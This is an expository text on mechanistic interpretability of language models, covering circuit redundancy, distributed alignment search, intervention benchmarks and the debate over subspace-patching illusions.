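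If a network holds backup copies of information, that information is more spread out than removing single components suggests. If the network instead has components that counteract the main one, removing single components understates the main one's contribution, and the information may be quite concentrated. In the four models Ahmad and colleagues studied, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the effect of switching a statement between true and false.

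Not every circuit has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, then searched for replacements. It found no strong replacement in any of them, although a search for compact circuits could miss a backup made of many weak connections.

### The smallest set that works

Because scores for single components can mislead, researchers also test sets of components. Three numbers describe how a behaviour is spread over a network. The first is the size of the smallest sufficient set, which is the fewest components that can produce the behaviour without the rest. The second is the size of the smallest necessary set, which is the fewest components that stop the behaviour when removed together. The third is the number of disjoint sufficient sets, which is how many groups with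 no component in common could each produce the behaviour. The table shows these numbers for three simple arrangements of three components.

| Components the behaviour requires | Effect of removing one | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest necessary set | Disjoint sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Behaviour stops | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one | None | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Any two | None | 2 | 2 | 1 |

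Researchers most often try to minimize the size of the sufficient set, but this measure makes redundant networks look localized. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that the smallest set that preserves a behaviour includes every part of each AND arrangement but only one part of each OR arrangement, so it leaves out the redundant copies. A developer who wanted to remove the behaviour would also need to identify those copies.

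Finding the smallest set is also hard, since the number of possible sets doubles with every added component. Most searches therefore start with the whole network and discard components one at a time for as long as the behaviour survives. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to show how this can go wrong. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its output is 1 if an odd number of its six components are 1:

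- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise
- v₆ = 0

The output always equals x₂, because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. Suppose a search has narrowed the network to v₁, v₂ and v₃. Removing any one of them breaks the output, so the search stops and reports three components. But removing v₂ and v₃ together would leave v₁, which is enough to produce the correct output.

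The pair v₂ and v₄ is also sufficient, and it shares no component with v₁. Yet removing v₁ from the full network breaks the output, because v₃ and v₅ cancel v₂ and v₄. This could not happen if adding components to a sufficient set never broke it, since stopping the behaviour would then require removing at least one component from every disjoint sufficient set.

Something similar may happen in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for sets of connections that could complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they penalized the search for reusing its connections. They found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each set was under 4 percent of the total, and with either one, GPT-2 gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong name every time.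 They later found 20 such sets, as well as a set of just three connections. None of those three was indispensable, because the search could find another good set without it.

Yet removing either large set from the full network cut accuracy to about 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing between the names, even though more than 90 percent of the other set remained. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial in the full network, or the remaining connections interfere with the set that would work alone.

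Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found this way is one valid mechanism among many. This is a good reason not to call any such circuit the mechanism, but it is weaker evidence about how GPT-2 normally completes these sentences. The search adjusted thousands of switches until the task succeeded, so it may have assembled routes that the network doesn't ordinarily use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits found with different variants of the inputs can differ in structure and still be interchangeable, so finding two circuits doesn't show that a network has two mechanisms.

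### How many layers it takes to recall a fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for small sufficient sets of layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completes correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and intervened only at the name's tokens.

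They first asked when the model finishes processing the name. They copied the state at the name after a given layer into all later layers, which stops any further processing there, and found the earliest layer for which the model still answered "German".

They then looked for layers that the name's representation could skip. They passed the initial representation of "Angela Merkel" directly to a later layer and filled the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. At each step, they took the longest jump that preserved the answer. In one example, the representation could jump to layer 4 but not layer 5, and then from layer 4 to layer 8.

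Finally, they repeated the search but allowed the path to end later than it does in the ordinary run, and they often found a second path.

| Average or share of prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the main path, including the initial representation | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Last layer of the main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
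| Steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The models have 32 and 36 layers, so the main path usually lies in the first quarter of the network. Main paths are more often non-contiguous in Qwen than in Llama, where two thirds of them use every layer up to their last one. The evidence for redundancy is strong in both models. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one produced another working path.

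The state at the end of a path is often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only this final state and filled all earlier layers with activations from the other prompt, the model failed on 44.5 percent of the main paths in Llama and 56 percent in Qwen. The model evidently also uses the name from earlier layers when it processes later words in the prompt. Patching only the final state would miss this part of the computation.

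The activations from the other prompt might have distorted the paths, so Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without them. The number of steps hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. The number of layers a fact requires therefore seems fairly robust, while the depth of the alternative path depends partly on the method.

We can't get the number of disjoint sufficient sets from these results, because an alternative path could share some layers with the main one. The search also tried few of the possible combinations, so there may be many more paths. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the models ever use the alternative paths in ordinary runs or whether these paths are leftovers from training.

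They conclude that each fact is stored across several layers, and suggest this could explain why the best place to edit a fact often isn't where patching locates it. But a layer can be necessary without storing any of the fact. It might only combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into one person, or convert the answer into a form that later layers can read. The paths show how many layers must process the name before the model can answer, but the fact could be stored in fewer.

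## Distributed alignment search: learning the subspace to exchange

The activation vector at one site usually carries several pieces of information. Copying the whole vector from a source run exchanges all of them, so it can show that a token matters without showing how the network stores any one piece, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. To test one piece, researchers have to exchange only the part of the vector that carries it. If that part is a direction combining thousands of coordinates, they first have to find the direction.

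*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn the direction, or subspace of several directions, to exchange. Gradient descent changes numbers in small steps to reduce an error. In DAS, the error is the disagreement between the network and a high-level causal model, a small algorithm with named variables that researchers propose as a description of what the network computes.

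### Comparing a network with an algorithm

A network that computes logical conjunction receives two inputs, each true or false, and outputs "true" only if both are true. A high-level causal model of this network could store the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then output "true" if both are true. Researchers can intervene on the causal model just as they can on a network. If they run the causal model on (false, true) but set V₁ to true, it outputs "true".

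An alignment map, written τ, links the two. It assigns each variable a part of the network and translates the activations there into a value of the variable, for example by reading any activation above 0.5 as "true". The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this map if

τ(N[i](x)) = H[τ(i)](τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i. N[i] is the network with some activations fixed at i, and H[τ(i)] is the algorithm with the matching variables fixed at the translated values. In other words, researchers get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

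Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often they meet it when the new activations come from a real run:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ τ(N[Y←s](b)) = H[X←s](b) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of a base input b and a source input s in a dataset D. The left side of the inner equation is the network's output on b when the part Y takes its value from s. The right side is the algorithm's output on b when the variable X takes its value from s. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, so IIA is the share of exchanges for which the algorithm predicts the network's output.

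Whether a score is good depends on the task. If half of the exchanges should leave the answer unchanged, even a part of the network that has no effect on the answer can score 50 percent.

### Two neurons and a rotation

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conjunction network that has only two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes:

- h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
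- h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The answer is "true" if the output is above zero, which happens only for the input (1, 1).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Suppose a researcher guesses that neuron 1 carries V₁, and tests this with the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). In the algorithm, copying V₁ from the source makes it true, and V₂ is already true, so the output should be "true". In the network, copying neuron 1 from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is "false" and the test fails.

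The first layer of this network only rotates the input by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives coordinates y₁ and y₂ that equal x₁ and x₂. On the base input they are (0, 1). Copying y₁ from the source run makes them (1, 1), and rotating forward gives the neurons the values 0.60 and 1.28. The output is now 0.08, so the network's answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

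V₁ therefore spreads over both neurons but lies along a single direction. That direction is only 20 degrees from the axis of neuron 1 and has a participation ratio of about 1.26, so a concentration metric would suggest that neuron 1 represents V₁ almost entirely by itself. IIA also suggests this, since copying neuron 1 fails only on the pair above, out of 16 possible pairs of base and source inputs, for an IIA of 94 percent. However, always answering "false" would already score 75 percent.

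A perfect IIA doesn't identify a unique direction either. If the threshold were 1.4 instead of 1.8, the network would still compute conjunction, and copying either neuron 1 or y₁ would give the right answer for all 16 pairs. IIA can't distinguish the two directions because it is calculated only from the yes-or-no output, which is the same for both.

### The algorithm

In a real network nobody knows the angle, so DAS has to learn the rotation. A researcher chooses a site, a variable of the causal model, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy. Training then repeats the following steps for many pairs of inputs:

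1. Run the network on the base input and the source input, and save the state at the site in each run.
2. Multiply both states by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them without stretching them.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
4. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network finish the base run.
5. Compare the network's output with the causal model's output after the same exchange.
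6. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Since only the first k rows of R determine what the patch exchanges, the new state has a simple form:

h′ = h(b) + KᵀK (h(s) − h(b))

The k rows of K are the learned directions, and h(b) and h(s) are the states in the base and source runs. The patch changes the state only within the subspace these directions span. To align several variables at once, DAS gives each variable its own block of rotated coordinates, so their subspaces are perpendicular.

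DAS uses gradient descent to avoid a brute-force search, which would be infeasible. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million subsets of 16 neurons, and testing them all would cover only one basis. In the experiments below, DAS took 8 to 19 minutes on a single graphics card.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network trained to classify whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer for (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, and the answer for (A, B, C, D) is true because neither does, while the answer for (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second pair, and compares the two results. The network solves the task perfectly on objects that weren't in its training data, but this doesn't show that it implements the obvious algorithm.

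The second network was BERT, trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in a single word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "taxi" entails "car". A negation reverses the answer, so although "sitars" entails "instruments", "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply that they are not playing instruments.

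The table gives the highest IIA for each causal model. To compare with neurons, the researchers replaced the learned rotation with the nearest rotation aligned with the neuron axes. The last column comes from a further test, described below the table.

| Variables in the causal model | DAS | Nearest neuron-aligned exchange | One input's identity, within the DAS subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 73% | – |
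| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 60% | 51% |
| Negation and word entailment | 100% | 51% | – |
| Word entailment | 100% | 47% | 98% |

These numbers are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation. They are strong evidence that the neuron basis was the wrong one for these variables, but they may exaggerate the gap. A direct search for neurons that carry both equality relations tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons. It therefore reached only 60 percent, less than the 73 percent in the table, and could have missed a better set.

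The perfect score for the two equality relations came from giving each relation eight dimensions in a layer of 16 neurons, so together they filled the layer. With two dimensions for each relation, IIA was 97 percent, and with one it was 88 percent. The relations are mostly, but not completely, confined to a few directions.

In the further test, the researchers kept the learned subspace fixed and trained a second rotation inside it to see whether half of the subspace encoded the identity of just one input. For the equality network, this scored no better than chance, so the network had computed whether the objects match and discarded their identities, at least from that subspace. For BERT, it scored up to 98 percent, so the subspace that had seemed to represent entailment actually stored the identities of the two words separately.

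Exchanging the two words also exchanges the relation between them. If a subspace contains "taxi" and "car", replacing its contents with "tree" and "elm" changes the answer exactly as flipping an entailment variable would, even if the network works out the relation only later. A perfect IIA therefore shows that the subspace carries enough information to determine the variable, but not that the network has already computed the variable there. Similarly, in a search for a learned objective, a variable such as "the rater will like this answer" could score perfectly at a site that holds only the question and the answer, before the network has evaluated either.

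### Learning the number of dimensions

Ordinary DAS requires researchers to fix k in advance and repeat the search for every value they want to try. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with a version called Boundless DAS. It gives every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source value to mix in. For a variable whose block runs from boundary b₁ to boundary b₂, coordinate j has the weight

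m(j) = σ((j − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − j)/β)

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. Because the edges are gradual, gradient descent can move the boundaries along with the rotation. As training proceeds, β shrinks and the edges become sharp, until each coordinate is either exchanged completely or left alone. The distance between the boundaries is then the learned number of dimensions.

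Distributed alignment search has been applied to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt contains an instruction to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gives a price. Alpaca answers correctly 85 percent of the time. Four causal models would solve the task perfectly, so the answers alone can't distinguish them.

| Variables in the causal model | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
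|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The two limits, stored as one interval | 72% | about 60% |

The first two describe Alpaca much better than the others. Wu and colleagues tested every fifth layer and found that the comparisons are complete around layer 10, a token or two after the price. In later layers the results appear at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The variable therefore appears at more than one site, and a researcher who examined only the last token in the early layers would miss it.

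At sites where the search succeeded, the subspace it found for each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions. Where the search failed, the subspace shrank to zero dimensions. Unlike a count of neurons, this measure of spread doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But it is only an upper bound, because a smaller subspace that the search missed might also work. A variable with only two values could in principle fit on one direction, so 200 dimensions is surprisingly many, and it is unclear how much of that size is due to Alpaca and how much to the search.

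The alignment also held in new conditions. After training with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, it scored 95 percent with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. It scored 83 percent both when irrelevant text preceded the prompt and when the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". With "True" and "False", however, the alignment no longer worked in the top layers at the last token, presumably because the state there already encodes the specific word to be output. On a randomly initialized model of the same design, the method reached at most 69 percent, about what a constant answer would score, and that alignment failed all these tests.

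A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. Wu and colleagues point out that a network may represent a variable in a strongly non-linear way that no rotation can isolate, or may use an algorithm that nobody thought to test.

### What a partial score means

An IIA of 70 percent could mean that the causal model is right for 70 percent of the inputs, or that it is slightly wrong about all of them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) studied this with GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The paper tested causal models with a variable for one of the numbers, for the sum of two of them, or for the sum of all three.

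Up to about layer 4, the three separate numbers are easy to isolate, which suggests that the network hasn't added anything yet. By layer 11, only the total can be isolated. In between, several causal models fit partially at the same layer. But the variable for the total has an IIA of 100 percent at every layer, because a subspace that carries all three numbers determines their sum, just as BERT's pair of words determined entailment. Pîslar and colleagues call this causal model trivial because its only variable is the answer.

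To describe the layers in between, they let different inputs follow different causal models. They recorded which exchanges succeeded for each pair of inputs. For each causal model, they then collected as many inputs as possible while keeping IIA above a chosen level, and assigned the rest to the trivial model. The share of inputs with a non-trivial causal model measures how much the explanation covers.

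Raising the required IIA lowers the share of inputs that a causal model covers. Another experiment used GPT-2 small, trained on logical formulas such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, when the required IIA was 100 percent, meaning that every exchange had to succeed, a single causal model covered at most half of the inputs. Combinations of two models covered 75 percent in one case and 88 percent in another. When the required IIA was 80 percent, every causal model tested covered all the inputs, so a score of 80 percent on this task hardly distinguishes one explanation from another. An IIA is therefore more informative when reported with the share of inputs it applies to.

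The procedure for combining causal models chooses the inputs for each model based on which exchanges succeeded, and those inputs need not have anything in common. Without a rule that predicts which causal model a new input will follow, the combined model may partly be a list of the cases that happened to work.

### Comparison with other ways of choosing features

DAS learns a subspace for one variable. The alternatives start from an existing list of features and select those that seem to carry the variable. The list can consist of single coordinates, sparse autoencoder features, or the directions along which the activations vary most, as found by principal component analysis (PCA).

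*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, a researcher runs Llama 2 7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and patches in the continent features from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". With the same patch on "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". The score is the average of the two success rates, so a method that exchanges too much raises the first rate but lowers the second.

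*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods on more tasks and newer models. One task uses multiple-choice questions and separates two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter that labels it. Suppose the correct option is second and labeled B in the base prompt, but fourth and labeled Z in the source prompt. Exchanging the position should make the model answer with the letter of the fourth option in the base prompt, while exchanging the letter should make it answer "Z".

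The table shows results for RAVEL on held-out prompts, and for three MIB variables in Llama 3.1 8B. The MIB figures are average IIA across layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Features exchanged | RAVEL score | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carried one in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 57.3 | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected coordinates | 49.8 | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
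| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 46.8 | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Selected PCA directions | 39.1 | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Whole vector | 39.5 | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest score in every column, and sparse autoencoder features do no better than plain coordinates. But DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions on the same kind of exchange that the benchmark measures, so Mueller and colleagues treat its score as a ceiling for methods that find features without such supervision. The rotation for a single site in Alpaca also has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and a search this flexible can find directions that change the output through routes the network doesn't normally use, or that have a larger effect than the whole state.

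MIB gives stronger evidence for the second result, because Mueller and colleagues selected coordinates and autoencoder features with the same procedure. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues selected coordinates by training on exchanges but autoencoder features with a linear classifier, so the difference in selection method may explain part of the gap. Neither benchmark settles the dispute over neurons. In both, "neurons" means the coordinates of the residual stream, while the groups that defended neurons in 2026 meant those inside the MLP blocks, which neither comparison tested.

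At the best layer, different methods can perform equally well. For the letter of the correct answer, exchanging the whole vector at one token reaches 100 percent in Llama, the same as DAS, because at some layer that vector contains everything the model needs to answer. The carried one in two-digit addition is hard for every method. In the smaller model Gemma 2 2B, no method beat chance on average. The model may not use a carried one, or may represent it in a form that these methods can't isolate.

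RAVEL also shows that a subspace can score well for changing one attribute and still affect others. Ordinary DAS trains only on the intended changes. When Huang and colleagues used it to find a subspace for a city's continent, exchanging that subspace also changed the time zone in 62 percent of cases. They then added a penalty for unwanted changes, which raised the RAVEL score from 57.3 to 65.6 with only about 4 percent of the dimensions. Allowing more dimensions generally made the intended change more reliable but disturbed other attributes more often.

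Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, remained entangled even with the penalty. Five supervised methods with different training objectives separated the same pairs poorly, so the entanglement is probably a property of the model, which may not have a separate location for each attribute.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap between unsupervised and supervised methods or raised the best scores. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into many small regions, each with a few directions of its own, and finds them without a causal model. On the multiple-choice task, this method beats sparse autoencoders by up to 15 points and often comes close to the supervised methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team improved substantially on the MIB baselines with non-linear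 maps. Such maps can isolate variables that no rotation can, but they also give the search even more freedom.

The most recent benchmark, *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), uses editing to study concepts with many members, such as animals or countries. It draws random points from the region that a method assigns to a concept, inserts them into a model's activations, and checks whether the model writes fluently about many different members of the concept. Scores run from 0 to 2. In Gemma 3 1B, single directions scored 0.68 and 1.04, sparse autoencoder features scored 0.99, and subspaces centred on the concept's average activation scored between 1.54 and 1.59.

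Most of that advantage came from the centre. In the same model, random points around the average scored 1.39 with no subspace, although this worked much worse in the other three models. Changing the number of dimensions from 1 to 16 made little difference to the centred subspaces, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how many dimensions a concept occupies.

Appapogu and colleagues didn't test DAS, and their finding about the centre doesn't apply to it. A DAS patch adds only the difference between two real states within the learned subspace, so any constant offset cancels out. Inserting a point near the average animal can make a model write about animals even if the surrounding subspace plays no part in how the model distinguishes a lion from a sparrow. An interchange intervention between a sentence about lions and one about sparrows would test that distinction directly.

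## The subspace-patching illusion and the dispute over dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until exchanging it changes the network's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the search can succeed with a direction that the network doesn't seem to use, which they call an interpretability illusion. Such a direction combines two others, neither of which would change the answer if exchanged alone. Several researchers who developed DAS rejected the label, and the two groups still draw different conclusions from largely the same measurements.

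### How two inert directions combine

For a single direction v of length 1, the DAS patch reduces to:

h′ = h(b) + (v · Δ) v, where Δ = h(s) − h(b)

The patch can change the output only if the base and source states differ along v (otherwise v · Δ is zero) and some later part of the network responds to movement along v. A direction that meets both conditions appears to carry information from the input to the output, but it can meet each condition because of a different component.

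A disconnected direction, d, varies with the input, but nothing downstream reads it. A dormant direction, m, could change the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. Patching along d moves the state without any effect, and patching along m copies a value that was already there. Now suppose that d and m are perpendicular, and that v lies between them at an angle α:

v = d cos α + m sin α

Since Δ has no component along m, v · Δ equals (d · Δ) cos α. The patch adds this multiple of v, which moves the state along m by

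(d · Δ) sin α cos α

The difference between the inputs along d, which normally has no effect, now moves the state along m, a direction in which it never moves on ordinary inputs. The factor sin α cos α reaches its maximum of ½ at α = 45°. A search that rewards large effects should therefore tend towards equal parts of the disconnected direction d and the dormant direction m.

### A network with three hidden units

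Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x. Unit 1 is disconnected because its output weight is zero. Unit 2 is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output. Unit 3 carries x to the output.

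Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What the patch exchanges | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the base and source states differ by 4/√2 along the direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). Unit 3 keeps its base value of 1, but unit 2 is now 2 and, with an output weight of 2, contributes the missing 4. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy is perfect for both unit 3 and the direction that leaves unit 3 unchanged.

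### The direction in GPT-2's MLP

To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues returned to the GPT-2 small task about Mary and John, with sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Kevin Wang and colleagues had found earlier that heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause and write this position signal to the residual stream at the last token. Heads in layers 9 and 10 read the signal, attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little.

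Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the activation space of that MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the 768-dimensional residual stream just after it. The base and source sentences differ only in the order of the two names in the opening clause. "Mary" is correct for both, so switching the whole input wouldn't change the answer. Copying only the position signal should make the later heads attend to the wrong name, so that the model answers "John".

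They checked each direction with what is now known as the null-space test. The MLP's neurons affect the rest of the model only through a matrix of output weights, W, which turns their 3,072 activations into 768 numbers. W must therefore map at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space to zero. These dimensions form the null space of W, and every direction in it is disconnected. The perpendicular dimensions, which do affect W's output, form its row space. Any learned direction splits into a null-space part and a row-space part. If the direction really carries the signal, patching along the row-space part alone should work about as well, since the null-space part doesn't affect W's output. If the effect collapses, the patch depended on the null-space part.

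The residual stream has no exact null space, because later heads together read every direction in it. For the residual direction, the researchers' stand-in for the row space was therefore the 192 dimensions that the three main name-copying heads read.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100 percent, the model has no preference between them, and a negative number means the patch increased the model's preference for the right name. The last column shows how often the model gave the wrong name after a patch.

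| What the patch exchanges | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

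The MLP direction has a substantial effect, although exchanging the whole MLP activation has none in the intended direction. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. Its two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the derivation predicts. The residual direction keeps nearly all of its effect without its null-space part. Its effect is still larger than that of the whole residual state, and Tanyel and Ayvaz see both cases of a direction having more effect than the full activation as part of a more general pattern in learned patches.

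Other evidence supports the distinction. Before the patch, the MLP's output carries only a weak trace of the name's position in the direction that the later heads read. The patch makes this trace strong and reverses its sign. By contrast, the learned residual direction receives the position signal only from the heads known to write it. This direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

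Makelov and colleagues also learned a 100-dimensional subspace in the same MLP, since a single direction might have been too small to capture how the MLP represents the position. Patching this subspace raised the effect only to 62 percent. Splitting every direction into its null-space and row-space parts cut the effect to 17 percent, even though the patch then exchanged twice as many dimensions. The same split in the residual stream left the effect at about 200 percent.

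### Why such directions are easy to find

In their most informative experiment, Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had a normal size. Because a random MLP could make the model produce nonsense, they left the real MLP in place and added only the change that a patch caused in the random one's output. DAS found a direction in the random MLP that reduced the logit difference even more than the one in the trained MLP. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so a successful direction there can't show that the MLP represents the names' positions.

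It works because an MLP between a writer and a reader almost always has both ingredients. Its neurons receive the residual stream, which already contains the signal, so their activations vary with the signal. In every layer of GPT-2 small except the first, most of the geometry of the MLP's inputs is preserved after the nonlinearity and projection onto the null space, so a disconnected direction that separates the two cases is usually available. W can also produce any vector in the residual stream, so some combination of neurons would write the signal that later heads read, even if the MLP never writes it on ordinary inputs.

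Running DAS on one MLP after another could therefore make a representation look more distributed than it is. If layer 5 writes a variable and layer 15 reads it, the search might find a working direction in every MLP in between, even though the information bypasses those MLPs through the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream instead, because every update to a token has to pass through it. They also recommend testing a direction on more than its effect on the output.

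They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction in an MLP so that patching along it would make the model give the second fact's answer to the first fact's prompt. This often worked, but patching along only the direction's row-space part, or patching the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect. Patching along a learned direction corresponds closely to making a small change to the MLP's weights, so the result bears on whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored.

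### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, first applied the null-space test to unit 3 of the three-unit network, the direction that Makelov et al. regard as faithful. This direction splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, patching the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the row-space part raises it to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the original effect, so by this standard unit 3 fails the test.

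The calculation supports a more general geometric argument. A network's inputs produce only some of the possible activations, and in the toy network those activations form the line through (1, 0, 1). An interchange intervention copies variation along this line, and training does not push the line to be perpendicular to the null space of the next layer. A faithful representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues agree that directions of the kind found in GPT-2's MLP are probably common, but they regard them as facts about the geometry of representations rather than illusions.

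They also argue that the toy network has more than one correct description. Keep unit 3 as it is, and replace units 1 and 2 with coordinates along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The three coordinates now contribute x, −x and x to the output:

y = x − x + x

The network copies its input to two places and also holds the negative of one copy, which cancels it. Exchanging one copy gives the same answer as exchanging the other, and causal abstraction doesn't require that only one of them be the true location.

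Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction in GPT-2 had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 4.2 percent, on a task the model solves about 92 percent of the time. Their earlier work on Alpaca had found accuracies around 85 percent, even in new conditions. They interpret 4.2 percent as a failure to find any relevant structure, so a researcher using the standard score would never have mistaken this direction for a representation of the name's position. When they repeated the search, accuracy was about 4 percent for the MLP and 70 percent for the residual stream after layer 8.

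They also distrust the logit measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it halves the logit difference without changing any answers. In the experiments on facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair, and the matching causal model returns the source input's answer. A direction fitted this way might not work for any other pair.

The criticism of the fact experiments is hard to answer, because testing each direction on its own training pair can't show that it represents anything general. The argument from 4.2 percent is weaker. GPT-2's average logit difference is about 3.5, which gives odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing that difference by 46.7 percent lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, so the model still answers correctly but is much less confident. Makelov and colleagues note that four heads write the position signal, so even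 a component that contributes substantially may fail to reverse the answer alone.

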